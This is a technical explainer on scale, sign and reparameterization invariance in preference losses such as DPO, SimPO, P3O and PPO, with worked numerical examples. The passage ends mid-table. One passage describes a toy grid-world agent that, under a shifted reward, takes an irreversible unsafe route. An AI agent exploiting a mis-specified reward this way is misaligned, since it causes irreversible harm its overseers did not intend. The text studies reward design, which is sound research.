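# Scale, Sign and Reparameterization Invariance in Preference Losses

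## What a preference loss is and what it can be invariant to

A preference loss is an objective for training a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the loss determines how the model's probabilities are adjusted in response. Developers use these losses late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, safer or more accurate. The best known is DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Many variants have followed, and *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compared 33 methods of learning from preferences.

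A loss is invariant to a transformation when the transformation leaves it unchanged. For example, the DPO loss does not change when five points are added to the reward of every response to a prompt. It also does not change when both responses in a pair become twenty thousand times less likely, which is more troubling in an objective for training a text generator. Many of the differences between preference losses concern which transformations they are invariant to.

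### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Each item of data consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To turn such choices into a loss, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

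$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function σ is the link function here, which converts a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, an advantage of 0.4 gives 60%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. They then train the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy and the symbol π, to maximize the KL-regularized objective

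$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

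DPO trains the policy on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It needs only the log-probability of a whole response, and since a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, that is a sum over tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

No term in the sum is positive, so long responses tend to have lower totals than short ones. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's gives the log-ratio, and the DPO loss compares the log-ratios of the two responses:

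$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Δ is the margin, and β times a log-ratio is the implicit reward, which takes the place of the reward model. In the notation of *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the full reward also contains an offset that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Other losses apply a different function to the same margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss gives IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), and replacing it with a hinge loss gives the ranking part of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration).

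### One pair under six transformations

Take a short chosen response and a rejected one three times as long.

| Response | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Log-ratio | Policy average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −30 | −32 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Rejected | 60 | −72 | −70 | −2 | −1.2 |

The margin is 2 − (−2) = 4. At β = 0.1, the model assigns the label a probability of σ(0.4), or about 60%, and the loss is 0.513. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss on this pair has therefore fallen a little.

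A **reward shift** adds to the reward an amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The implicit rewards here are 0.2 and −0.2. Adding 5 to each leaves their difference at 0.4, so the Bradley-Terry probability and the loss don't change. Rafailov and colleagues treat any two rewards that differ in this way as equivalent. Gaikwad chooses one of these equivalent rewards by convention, requiring the scores for a prompt to sum to zero.

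**Positive rescaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This keeps the order of the responses but changes the preference probability. Doubling the difference from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the probability from 60% to 69% and lowers the loss from 0.513 to 0.371. The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product, so a margin of 8 at β = 0.05 also gives 0.513. Some losses remove the scale. *ξ-DPO* (2026) divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which cancels any common positive factor. For this pair, the result is −0.11 for any β.

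**Common log-probability shift.** Lowering both policy log-probabilities by 10, to −40 and −82, changes the log-ratios to −8 and −12, but the margin is still 4 and the loss is still 0.513. Each response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The subtraction in the margin cancels this shift just as it cancels a reward shift. However, a reward shift applies to all responses to a prompt and does not change what the model writes, whereas this shift changes the probabilities of the two responses in the pair. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, the probability these two lose goes to other responses.

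**Change of length.** Suppose the rejected response grows to 120 tokens while its average log-probability per token stays the same under both models. Its log-ratio goes from −2 to −4, which raises the margin from 4 to 6 and lowers the loss from 0.513 to 0.437. Length normalization, or dividing by the number of tokens, removes this dependence. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the score and drops the reference model. This reverses the order of the original pair, with the rejected response scoring −1.2 and the chosen one −1.5.

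Developers use both summed and length-normalized forms of DPO. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO with summed log-probabilities and β = 0.5, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a length-normalized version with β = 25. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both forms in its experiments. For OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it divides each log-ratio by the length of the response and sets β = 5. Per-token averages are much smaller than sums, so the length-normalized form needs a larger β to give the logistic function inputs of similar size. Dividing log-ratios by length keeps the worked pair in its labelled order, with a margin of 0.1 + 0.033 = 0.133.

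Length normalization also makes the loss depend on a log-probability shift common to both responses. After the drop of 10, the normalized log-ratios are −0.4 for the chosen response and −0.2 for the rejected one, so the margin is −0.2. The chosen response has the larger decrease because it is shorter and the drop is divided by fewer tokens. If the chosen response were the longer one, the same drop would raise the margin, so length normalization does not reliably prevent falling probabilities.

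**Change of reference model.** Suppose we keep the policy fixed and replace the reference with one that gives the responses log-probabilities of −29 and −74. The log-ratios are now −1 and 2, so the margin is −3 and the loss is 0.854. The margin is the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the policy minus the same gap under the reference. The policy's gap is 42, and the reference's gap has risen from 38 to 45, so the margin has fallen from 4 to −3. Lowering both of the reference's log-probabilities by 10 would not change the margin or the loss.

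**Reparameterization** means writing the same model or objective in other variables. A reward network that outputs 0.2 and −0.2 and a policy with log-ratios of 2 and −2 at β = 0.1 both assign 60% probability to the labeled preference, so they fit this comparison equally well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states that maximum likelihood estimation is invariant to reparameterization in general, provided the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of reward functions. A change of variables that also narrows or widens that set can change the fit.

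### Value, gradient and optimum

Calling a loss "unchanged" under a transformation can mean that its value, the training update, or the best attainable model stays the same. Adding a constant to the loss changes only its value. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant changes its value and gradient but not the minimizing policy.

For example, Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, divides the DPO loss by β. For the worked pair, this raises the loss from 0.513 to 5.13 and the size of its derivative with respect to the margin from 0.040 to 0.401. With plain stochastic gradient descent, this is equivalent to making the learning rate ten times higher. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW offset part of this effect. Kruzhilov stresses that both forms have the same optimum, but a training run of fixed length may stop at a different point.

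Two different policies can have the same loss value. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3.

Claims that two losses are "equivalent" need the same care, because losses that rank responses identically can train a model differently. Gaikwad's method treats objectives as equivalent if they produce the same preference orderings and the same optimal decisions, and it puts ten objectives, including DPO and cDPO, in one class. On a pair that always carries the same label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The cDPO loss, whose gradient Kruzhilov lists, allows for a fraction ε of wrong labels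 and has its minimum where σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε. With β and ε both at 0.1, that is a margin of about 22. The two losses therefore agree on which response is better but disagree on how far to separate the responses.

### Three meanings of "sign"

The word "sign" has three uses in this literature, and the simplest concerns the order of the pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) orders the two responses independently of the label, for instance by hashing their text, and records the annotator's choice as +1 or −1. The loss is the logistic loss of the label times the scaled margin. Swapping the responses flips the sign of the margin. If the label flips too, the loss stays the same, as it should, because the order in which a file lists two answers carries no information. If only the label flips, the worked pair's margin counts as −4 and the loss rises from 0.513 to 0.913.

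Tang and colleagues treat preference learning as binary classification. The sign of the model's reward difference is its decision, and the label is +1 or −1, which records which response is preferred but not by how much. A loss that counted only wrong decisions would be invariant to every positive rescaling of the reward difference. Such a loss is hard to optimize, so practical methods substitute smooth or piecewise-linear functions, which depend on the size of the difference.

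Whether preference data contain information about the size of reward differences depends on how annotators make errors. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares annotators who never err with annotators who err more often when two options are close in value. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while noisy comparisons, repeated without limit, also reveal the differences in reward. For example, if 60% of judgments favor one response, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That number depends on the assumed form of the noise as much as on the votes. A single label on a single pair gives only the sign of the difference.

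"Sign" can also refer to the direction in which training moves each response. One would like a gradient step not to lower the chosen response's probability and not to raise the rejected one's. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update for any loss on a pair as

$$d_w \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - d_l \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x),$$

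where θ stands for the model's parameters and the incentive coefficients $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the weights with which the loss pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down. In DPO both equal βσ(−βΔ), which is 0.040 for the worked pair. Their equality is the invariance to a common log-probability shift in another form: if moving both log-probabilities together never changes the loss, the two derivatives must cancel. SimPO divides each weight by the length of its response, so there the coefficients differ whenever the lengths do.

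Positive coefficients do not guarantee the desired movement, because both responses depend on the same parameters and a step that lowers one can drag the other down with it. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. For very small steps, Chen and colleagues show, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate

$$d_w \|s_w\|^2 - d_l\, \rho\, \|s_w\| \|s_l\|.$$

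Suppose ρ = 0.6 and the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's. With equal coefficients, and the chosen gradient's length as the unit, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one in proportion to 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. Both fall, but the rejected one falls further, so the margin grows and the loss improves. This is called likelihood displacement. A natural aim after supervised fine-tuning, according to Chen and colleagues, is for the chosen log-probability to hold or rise while the rejected one holds or falls, though they don't consider this best in every case. For positive ρ, it happens only if the ratio $d_w/d_l$ lies between $\rho\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$ and $\|s_l\|/(\rho\|s_w\|)$. Here the range is 1.2 to 3.3, and DPO's ratio is outside it because it is always 1.

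### Why invariance is wanted, and when it does harm

The argument for invariance is that comparisons don't fully determine rewards. No number of comparisons can show whether two responses to a prompt have rewards of 1 and 2 or of 101 and 102. If training depended on this arbitrary choice, two equally accurate descriptions of the same annotators would produce different models.

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity in the reward as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data equally well give the same result in the intended use. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt passes this test, since Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective. Rescaling the reward by a positive constant fails when β stays fixed, because doubling the reward, for example, moves the optimal policy further from the reference model. Data that revealed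 only the order of the responses would therefore leave the reward's scale undetermined, even though the optimal policy depends on it.

There are reasons both for and against making a loss invariant to a common shift in the two log-probabilities. A comparison between two answers doesn't show how often a model should write either of them, so by the first argument a loss has good reason not to depend on the shift. But the model generates text by sampling from those probabilities, so the shift can affect what it writes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports runs on Pythia-410M, a small open model, in which the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely while their separation improved, and probability concentrated on other outputs. The margin is the same whether those outputs are better than either response or much worse.

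A correct margin does not ensure that the policy itself ranks the two responses correctly. Meng and colleagues checked how often the order of DPO's implicit rewards agreed with the order of average log-probabilities, which they take as an approximation of what guides generation. After DPO training, the two agreed on only about half of the training examples. Some of the disagreement comes from the reference model and some from length, since average log-probability removes both. The comparisons also cannot determine the absolute level of probability, which has to come from the starting model, the optimizer, or a further term in the loss.

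## Adding a constant to the reward in PPO, P3O and DPO

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy of the KL-regularized objective. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, which also yield DPO's loss. But the added constant can change the steps an algorithm takes toward that optimum, as it does for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

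### The optimal policy and its normalizing constant

Fix a prompt $x$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Now reweight the reference model by the exponential of the reward and divide by whatever makes the probabilities sum to one:

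$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

With this expression in place of $r$, the reference model drops out and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

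The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimal policy is $\pi_r$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. For two responses to the same prompt, however, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

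Putting this difference into the logistic loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi_r$, gives the DPO loss.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with reference probability 1/3, and their rewards are 1, −1 and 0. At β = 1, Z is 1.36 and the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Adding 5 to every reward multiplies both Z and each numerator by $e^5$, so Z rises to about 202 but the probabilities don't change.

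### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues prove two lemmas about equivalent rewards, which differ only by a shift $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. By the first lemma, equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under both the Bradley-Terry model and the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several responses. Under Plackett-Luce, the places in a ranking are filled one at a time, and each response is chosen with probability $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over the responses not yet placed. The shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{f(x)}$, so it cancels.

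The second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The proof is the same as in the example with three responses. The shift multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then show that each class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be expressed through a policy's log-ratios.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses the freedom to add a constant to assume that all rewards are positive, which is possible whenever the rewards have a lower bound.

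Adding $f(x)$ to the reward does change the best attainable value of the objective, by exactly $f(x)$. This is a problem for methods that use that value to choose among reward models, for example by favoring those with a high value to encourage exploration. A shift could raise the value without limit while fitting the preference data equally well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the ambiguity by measuring value relative to a fixed calibration policy, so the shift cancels there too.

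### Two sampled responses and a shift of 5

In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm invariant if equivalent rewards produce identical policy updates on a fixed batch of prompts and responses. This is a stricter condition than sharing an optimum. Plain policy-gradient training, which multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by its reward and averages the results, does not meet it.

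Suppose the parameters in the example above are three logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. The probabilities start out equal, and the batch contains A and B but not C. The table shows which way one step moves each logit.

| Update | Reward of A | Reward of B | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Raw, shifted by 5 | 6 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
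| Pairwise | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pairwise, shifted by 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

After the shift, the raw update raises B, the worst of the three, and sharply lowers C only because C was not in the sample.

The pairwise rows use the update behind P3O, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose. They start from the ordinary policy gradient and subtract the policy's expected reward, which does not change the gradient on average. They then replace that expected reward with the reward of a second sampled response, and average over the two orders of the pair. For samples from the current policy, the result is

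$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The full algorithm adds weights for samples drawn from a slightly older policy and clips large changes, either separately for each response or jointly for the pair. Both versions use the reward only as a difference, so the invariance holds exactly.

DPO on a fixed dataset never uses a numerical reward. To compare it with the other two algorithms, Wu and colleagues run it online. The policy generates two responses, and a reward model labels the first as better with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so the expected update stays the same.

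### Where PPO's loss depends on the shift

PPO trains a second network, the critic or value function $V$, to predict the reward that a partial response will eventually earn. The policy loss weights each token by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. The usual estimator is generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

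Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $T$ is the last token, and γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that discount later terms. The reward model's score is applied at the last token. Adding $c$ to that score without changing the critic raises the advantage of token $t$ by $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}c$. (Wu and colleagues print an exponent one higher, which doesn't affect the argument.) Since $c$ can be any number, the shift can change the size or even the sign of an advantage, and therefore the policy update. Wu and colleagues' theorem is that P3O and DPO are invariant to reward shifts and that PPO, "given the same initialization of V", is not.

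For a single-token response, the advantage is $r - V(x)$, so adding $c$ to the reward leaves it unchanged only if the critic's prediction $V(x)$ also rises by $c$.

### P3O's results

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a policy of 6 billion parameters, and on answering questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with Pythia policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model based on GPT-J scored the responses in both tasks. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for PPO and reused it for P3O and online DPO.

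On summarization, P3O reached almost the same top reward as the other methods with less drift from the reference model, and DPO's KL divergence was 25% higher at equal reward. On question answering, P3O's reward was higher by 0.1 to 0.3. The checkpoints that they selected for direct comparison on that task had these averages:

| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
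| KL divergence per response | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Tokens per response | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O won 57.0% of comparisons against PPO and 69.3% against the starting model. DPO won 45.4% of comparisons against P3O with GPT-4 as the judge, but 49.5% with the reward model.

These results support P3O as an algorithm but give little evidence of how much the invariance contributed, because P3O also has no critic and updates on whole responses, whereas PPO updates token by token. The ablations varied clipping and the KL coefficient. Wu and colleagues do not report training PPO on the same reward model with different constants added, which would have tested the effect of invariance directly.

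### How much of the shift a learned baseline removes

One can defend PPO by replying that its critic is meant to remove such constants. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) notes that, in the plain policy gradient, subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't bias the gradient. Adding a constant to the reward is the same as subtracting a baseline of the opposite sign, so it makes individual steps noisier but doesn't change their average. Over all possible samples, every row of the table of logits averages to 0.33 for A, −0.33 for B and 0 for C.

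The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes initializing the critic from the reward model as standard practice, established by OpenAI's InstructGPT. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training framework, does the same and also freezes the policy at first while the critic adjusts. Two equivalent reward models then produce different initial critics, each with some of its own model's offset, so the theorem's condition of a shared initialization no longer holds. The critic's initial offset only approximately matches the reward model's, since a reward model learns to score finished responses and a critic has to make predictions from unfinished ones.

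A critic whose predictions start far off may need many rounds of training to correct them. The PPO settings in *VinePPO* (2024), used for experiments on mathematical reasoning, include value clipping at 0.2, which limits how far a prediction moves in each round. At that rate, a critic that starts 5 too low needs roughly 25 rounds, or about 12,800 responses at 512 per round.

Normalization does not always remove a constant added to the reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes subtracting the mean advantage of each minibatch. This removes a constant common to all prompts if it shifts every advantage by the same amount, but it does not remove offsets that differ between prompts. If a batch contains equal numbers of responses to two prompts, one with an offset of 5 and the other with none, subtracting the mean leaves offsets of 2.5 and −2.5. The reward whitening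 in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rescales the rewards and then adds their mean back, so it keeps even a common constant.

Only the part of a prompt's offset that the critic has not learned remains. With λ below 1, this part can also bias the update, because its effect on a token depends on how much text follows. With $c = 5$, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, for example, the advantage of the first token rises by 1.9 in a response of 20 tokens and by 0.24 in one of 60. Until the critic adjusts, a positive shift therefore favors openings that lead to short responses, and a negative shift favors openings that lead to long ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (2026) describes GRPO as PPO with a group baseline in place of the critic. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt, which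 removes the offset exactly.

### A constant added at every step

In the cases so far, the constant is added once per response. In robotics and games, an agent usually collects a reward at every step, and annotators often compare short clips of its behavior. If both clips have $T$ steps, adding $a$ to the reward at each step adds $aT$ to both totals, so the comparison does not change. But when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the same constant encourages longer episodes if $a$ is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

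Frye and Feige (2019) give an example in *PARENTING* using a small grid world. The agent must reach a goal, but a box blocks its way. If it takes the quickest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. A longer route avoids this. A reward model gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise.

| Route | Steps | Total reward | Total after subtracting 1 per step |
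|---|---|---|---|
| Through the box, irreversible | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Around it, safe | 7 | 1 | −6 |

The safe route has the higher total under the original reward but not under the shifted one, because the order reverses once the penalty exceeds half a point per step. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot distinguish the two reward models. A developer could tune the average reward until the agent behaves well, but Frye and Feige object that this would have to be repeated for each task and would itself involve trying unsafe settings. They instead train the policy directly to predict which action the human prefers.

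Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove the general result and give a starker example. Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes an agent forever avoid the goal it would otherwise hurry to reach. In their grid worlds with episodes of varying length, learning from summed rewards performed very badly with both synthetic and human preferences when they left the constant uncorrected.

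*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one repair, which is to let a finished episode continue indefinitely in a state where the reward is always 0. Clips can then include time after the episode ends. If annotators compared seven-step clips of the two routes, the clip of the shorter route would include two steps of zero reward, so subtracting 1 from the reward at each step before the episode ends would lower the totals by 5 and 7. The constant would no longer cancel, and the annotators' choices would carry information about it.

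Language-model preference data usually compare complete responses of different lengths, so adding a constant to the reward for each token would change the difference between their total rewards. Adding 0.1 per token gives a 20-token response 2 extra points and a 60-token response 6. The lemmas on equivalent rewards concern a constant added once to the whole response, regardless of its length.

### Comparing rewards across prompts

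Wu and colleagues also conclude from the first lemma that scores should not be compared across prompts, since preference data reveal only differences within a prompt, and that an ideal algorithm would filter out the offset as noise. But developers do compare scores across prompts when they use a reward model to pick the best responses from a large dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether removing the offset helps. They scored four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30%. They then computed the reward model's average score on twelve other responses to each prompt, subtracted it from the original scores for that prompt, and repeated the selection.

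The subtraction preserves the ranking within every prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models. Without it, the selected sets averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences, whose offsets had carried useful information about quality even though the pairwise loss does not ensure this.

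Training can supply that information deliberately. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted 1.7-billion-parameter reward models to the ratings, with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. The term raised the helpfulness of the selected set by 0.118 points, even though accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% with the term, 76.1% without).

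## Replacing the reward model by the policy

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model because the policy's log-ratios can serve as one. This works for any reward as long as the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A neural network can represent only some distributions, so whether DPO matches two-stage RLHF depends on which rewards the separate reward model in RLHF could represent.

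### One log-ratio reward in every class

Rafailov and colleagues' reparameterization theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Under these conditions, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π is a probability distribution over responses.

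Each class of rewards that differ only by a shift $f(x)$ contains exactly one reward equal to β times the log-ratio of a policy to the reference policy. We get it by taking any reward in the class and subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$, the normalizing term that cancels in the DPO loss, which leaves β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy. It is unique because if two policies π and π′ give rewards that differ by a shift $f(x)$, then $\pi = \pi' e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and since both sets of probabilities sum to one, $f(x)$ must be zero.

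In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, the rewards were 1, −1 and 0. At β = 1, log Z is 0.31, so the policy's log-ratios are 0.69, −1.31 and −0.31. A reward network could output these numbers or add 100 to each, but a policy's log-ratios can't all shift by the same amount because its probabilities must sum to one.

### When DPO and two-stage RLHF agree

Let Π be the set of policies that the network can represent, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy in Π that makes the preference labels most likely. Minimizing the DPO loss exactly gives $\hat\pi$. Suppose that the reward model in two-stage RLHF can represent all the implicit rewards of policies in Π and, up to reward shifts, no others. The best-fitting reward is then $\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its normalizing constant is 1, so the KL-regularized objective reduces to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, which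 is largest when π equals $\hat\pi$. The second stage therefore returns the same policy that DPO finds directly.

The argument doesn't require Π to contain every policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) includes a theorem that standard DPO and standard RLHF have the same set of optimal solutions under constrained policy classes. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for reward models that are sums of a policy's token log-probabilities, assuming exact optimization. Their version with a reference model also assumes that Π contains the policies that fit the labels best among all policies. They describe the result as saying that maximum likelihood is invariant to reparameterization. It implies that training a reward model first has no benefit, since sampling from the policy creates no new human judgments.

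In their experiments, however, fitting a separate reward model first worked better. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so a difference in optimizer could not explain the results. Offline training used the original preference pairs. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, and sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy. They then used the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst as the new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant across dataset sizes.

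Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training on limited data finds the simple reward more easily than the complicated policy, and reinforcement learning then searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. If so, the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing. They tested two such cases. Online training gained at most about one percentage point with two-word summaries, and nothing with a reward that counted overlap with a human-written reference summary.

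These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best fit within a class, not how easily gradient descent finds a good fit from limited data. The match between the classes was also only approximate, because the reward models had an extra output layer and scored whole responses. Forcing a reward model to be a sum of token log-probabilities lowered its accuracy on held-out pairs.

### A policy that reverses the preferences

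The theorem gives no such guarantee when the reward model can represent rewards that the policy class cannot. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study this case. They assume that annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model with a true reward $r^*$, that data are unlimited, and that the optimizer finds the exact minimum of the loss. DPO then finds the implicit reward that solves

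$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\Pi}\ \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y')\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ is the set of implicit rewards of the policies in Π, $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between two responses, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the model's. The formula follows because the logistic loss on a pair equals this divergence plus an entropy that doesn't depend on the policy. Gopalan and colleagues describe the result as a weighted projection of the true reward $r^*$ onto $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$. If $r^*$ lies in that set, up to a reward shift, the weights don't affect the result, but otherwise they determine which errors remain after DPO.

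Their example has one prompt and three responses, here called D, E and F, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability one third. Raising the probability of D relative to F necessarily lowers the probability of E relative to F.

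Write $b$ for βθ. The true and the implicit reward differences are:

| Pair | True difference | Implicit difference | Value of b that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| D minus E | −1 | 2b | −0.5 |
| D minus F | 1 | b | 1 |
| E minus F | 2 | −b | −2 |

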